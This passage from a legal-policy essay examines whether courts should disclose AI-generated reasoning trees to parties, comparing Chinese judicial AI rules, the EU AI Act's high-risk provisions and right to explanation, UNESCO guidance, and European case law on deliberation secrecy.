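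The visible errors led to a correction within days. The opinion did not disclose the use of AI, which Neals explained only after a senator with the authority to ask questioned him. The case therefore supports both publishing the reasoning and Ananny and Crawford's point about power.

A false quotation is unusually easy to prove, though. Appeal courts that review the facts only for obvious errors, like the one in Macau, would probably overturn a finding based on the belief that nobody helps a stranger without being at fault. They would be less likely to overturn one based on the belief that a 19-year-old has many messages on her phone, even though that belief could matter just as much to the outcome.

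The reply also works only if the parties receive the tree, since they can't appeal against a step they have never seen. Disclosure could even weaken accountability if appeal judges took a detailed tree as a sign of careful thought and examined the findings less closely. Courts could test for this by giving appeal judges the same flawed judgment with and without a tree. Until someone does, the false-accountability argument is a poor reason to keep trees secret, though it is a good reason not to treat disclosure as sufficient.

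### Transparency for the supervisor

Lim and Akdemir compare courts in the United States, Britain and Australia with courts in China. They find that "transparency" in the common law courts is supposed to help the parties understand and challenge a decision, while in China it mainly allows a judge's superiors to monitor her.

Their main example is Faxin 2.0, a national platform that the Supreme People's Court supports. It shows judges similar cases and the usual range of outcomes. If a judge's draft departs materially from the recommendation, the system issues a warning, records it under her account and may trigger a review by her supervisors. It also logs every search and recommendation that she accepts or overrides. If she wants to award damages outside the suggested range, the parties will see her judgment and reasons, but not the range, the warning or any effect the internal review had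 on the outcome.

This arrangement has all five parts of accountability. The judge answers to her superiors for departing from the recommendation, the log is the record, and her performance evaluation is the consequence. But it gives Ms Caro no way to challenge anything.

It could also work against the aim of reducing bias. If a system like this recommended a prejudiced rule of experience, a judge who rejected it might have to explain herself to her superiors, while one who accepted it would not. Lim and Akdemir point out that Chinese courts evaluate judges partly on how often higher courts reverse them and how consistently they follow guidance, so going along with the system can be a sensible career choice. (Their account of Faxin relies largely on official descriptions from 2019 and 2020, so everyday practice may be different now.)

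The common law courts often fall short of their own ideal. Lim and Akdemir note that courts have asked for proof that COMPAS and DNA analysis software are accurate overall, but not for an explanation of the particular result. Ms Caro could know that the system was highly accurate overall and still not know why it produced the finding that she had deleted her messages.

### Chinese rules on judicial AI

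China's main national guidance on judicial AI is a set of opinions that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022. They require AI to assist judges, not replace them, and leave responsibility for decisions with the judge. They also call for transparency in "technology development, product application and service operation", as Lim and Akdemir quote them. This transparency concerns the system, and the opinions ask that the relevant authorities be able to review and evaluate how it works. They do not entitle a party to see the system's output in her own case, so they would not require a court to disclose a tree.

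Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court has since added rules for AI agents, issued jointly with the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD) and a centre at Tsinghua University. According to SRIBD's summary, *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, courts must not delegate decisions to agents or use components that have not passed a security and compliance review. Nobody may disable or bypass the audit trail, and it must always be clear who is responsible for a decision.

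These rules would help preserve a record of how an agent built a tree. But the summary mentions no duty to show that record to the parties. It covers who answers questions and what record they answer with, but not whether anyone outside the court can ask them.

Lawyers can face stricter demands than judges. University of Oxford's *China* (2025), an overview of AI in Chinese criminal justice, reports that the Xiamen Maritime Court ordered lawyers in a civil case to fully disclose their use of AI and then issued guidelines for litigants. The court has good reason to ask because it needs to know whether a cited case is real, but Ms Caro has equally good reason to ask where the rule about her text messages came from.

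### Which trees European law treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI meant to help courts work out the facts and the law and apply the law to a particular case (European Union, 2024).

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what falls inside and outside this category. The examples do not mention reasoning trees, but they are close enough to suggest how the Commission would classify different designs.

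| Design | Closest example from the Commission | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers findings from the evidence and drafts reasons | Analysing the facts and drafting the reasoning of a judgment | High-risk |
| The model lists the evidence in date order with links to the file | Building a chronology without evaluating the material | Not high-risk |
| The judge writes the draft, and the model flags factual questions she has not addressed | Comparing a finished draft with the case file | Exempt |

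A company could not avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission looks at the modules' combined effect on the decision. To qualify for the exemption for checking a finished draft, a system must not assess whether a witness is credible, determine what happened or suggest how to answer the questions it raises.

Shen and colleagues' tree would almost certainly be high-risk. The exempt design is closer to what the experiments on writing reasons support, because the judge thinks the case through herself first. A lighter burden makes sense for a system with less influence, but a single prompt can still matter. If a program had prompted the judge in Mr Lambert's case about the driver of the green car, the verdict might have changed, and under the exemption nobody would have to tell the parties about the prompt.

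These classifications are not final. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What Ms Caro could demand under the Act

Most of the Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems are owed by the company to the court. As Prajescu and Confalonieri summarise them, the system must come with instructions that explain its capabilities and limits, and its users must be able to interpret its output. The system must also keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight, and its overseers should know that people tend to rely too much on machines. Green would object that knowing this does not enable them to resist the tendency.

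A court that uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about people must tell them that it does. Ms Caro would therefore learn that the court had used AI, but not what the AI had produced.

She might learn more from the right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86*, an online copy of the amended text. The right applies when a decision made "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system has legal effects that she believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

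This right probably doesn't include the tree. A court could explain that it used the system to organise the evidence and draft part of the reasons, and refer Ms Caro to the judgment for the rest. She could argue that an explanation of the AI's role is not meaningful unless it identifies the findings the AI contributed, and a tree would be a convenient way to show them. But the court might reply that the judge based her decision on the evidence and not on the AI's output. National law can also create exceptions to the right.

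According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decision-making, the right may have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already gives people rights over automated decisions. The GDPR is unlikely to help Ms Caro, because it does not cover criminal prosecutions and its main rule on automated decisions concerns those made without human involvement.

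### When the European rules apply

The requirements for high-risk judicial systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline presumably applies to courts, although the provision does not name them.

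The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality.

The right to an explanation is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether Ms Caro could use the right today.

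### UNESCO's guidance

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has published guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. Their principles include transparency, explainability, human oversight and accountability, but the guidelines are voluntary, so they cannot require a court to disclose a tree.

UNESCO's broader recommendation on the ethics of AI is also voluntary. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that it connects explainability with the right to a fair trial, because people can hardly challenge a decision they don't understand. It also calls for giving people access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights. A well-written judgment could satisfy this without a tree. In practice, both documents may mainly help a defendant argue that national law already gives her a right to see more.

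### Secret deliberations and the court file

Judges can object that disclosing a tree would expose their private thinking. Many countries, including France and Germany, keep judicial deliberations secret. Secrecy lets judges try out an argument, change their minds and disagree with colleagues without worrying about how it will look. If every draft became public, a judge might keep her doubts out of the system, and the record would become less informative.

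The European Court of Human Rights has given parties a right to see some of the material prepared for a court, but not all of it. In *Vermeulen v. Belgium* (1996), it held that the parties must be able to see and answer submissions meant to influence the court, even those from an independent legal officer. In *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), it rejected a complaint about a draft decision by the judge responsible for preparing a case, because it considered the draft an internal working document that the parties had no right to see.

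A reasoning tree has something in common with both. Like the French draft, it is part of the court's internal work on a decision. But a company built the system, and the model can introduce beliefs that neither the judge nor any party put forward. The rule that a 19-year-old normally has many messages on her phone is almost like testimony from a witness nobody called. If the judge intends to rely on it, Ms Caro should have a chance to respond.

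The comparison with a law clerk's memo is less convincing. Clerks can be prejudiced too, and parties in American courts do not see the memos clerks write for judges. But a clerk usually works for one judge or a small group, while the same model may suggest the same rule in hundreds of thousands of cases.

A reasonable compromise is to put the model's contribution in the court file and keep the judge's own notes secret. The parties should receive the model's contribution before the judgment, when their comments can still change the outcome. Courts can manage the risk that this reveals which way the judge is leaning. Many trial judges in California already publish tentative rulings, which the lawyers can argue against. Two trees, one for guilt and one for innocence, would reveal less about the judge's leaning than a tentative ruling does.

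### Which version to keep

A tree may go through many versions, and each one answers a different question.

| Version | What it can show | Who should be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first tree, with the documents and standard instructions it received | What the model contributed | The parties and the appeal court |
| The judge's own prompts and edits, with times | Whether she had already made up her mind, and what she rejected | An appeal court or disciplinary body with a specific reason |
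| The final tree | Which steps she adopted | Anyone who can read the judgment |

Keeping only the final version would give the neatest record, but it would also hide the most about how the judge reached that version. Suppose the model's first tree cited Ms Caro's birthplace as a reason to suspect her, and the judge deleted that reason. The final tree would look fair, but the judge would still have read the suggestion, and Ms Caro's lawyer would want to know that.

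The times matter because a model that writes reasons after the judge has decided may only reinforce her decision. A prompt such as "write the reasons for convicting" would be good evidence that she had decided first. But it would also reveal her thinking before the judgment was final, so the prompts should stay sealed unless someone has a specific reason to open them.

The court must also be able to run the same model again. Companies withdraw old models, and a test on a newer one would reveal little about the system that analysed Ms Caro's file. A court could require the company to keep the exact version available, or use a model that it can store on its own computers. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a criminal appeal can take longer. Courts should keep the records at least until the last possible appeal has ended.

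Detailed logs can be misused, as Faxin's link to performance evaluation suggests. If a court ranked judges by how often they overrode the model, judges would learn to override it less. The court should therefore keep the logs away from the people who evaluate judges, and give auditors court-wide totals without names, such as how often judges reject a particular rule. An auditor could then notice a bad rule even if each judge encounters it less than once a year.
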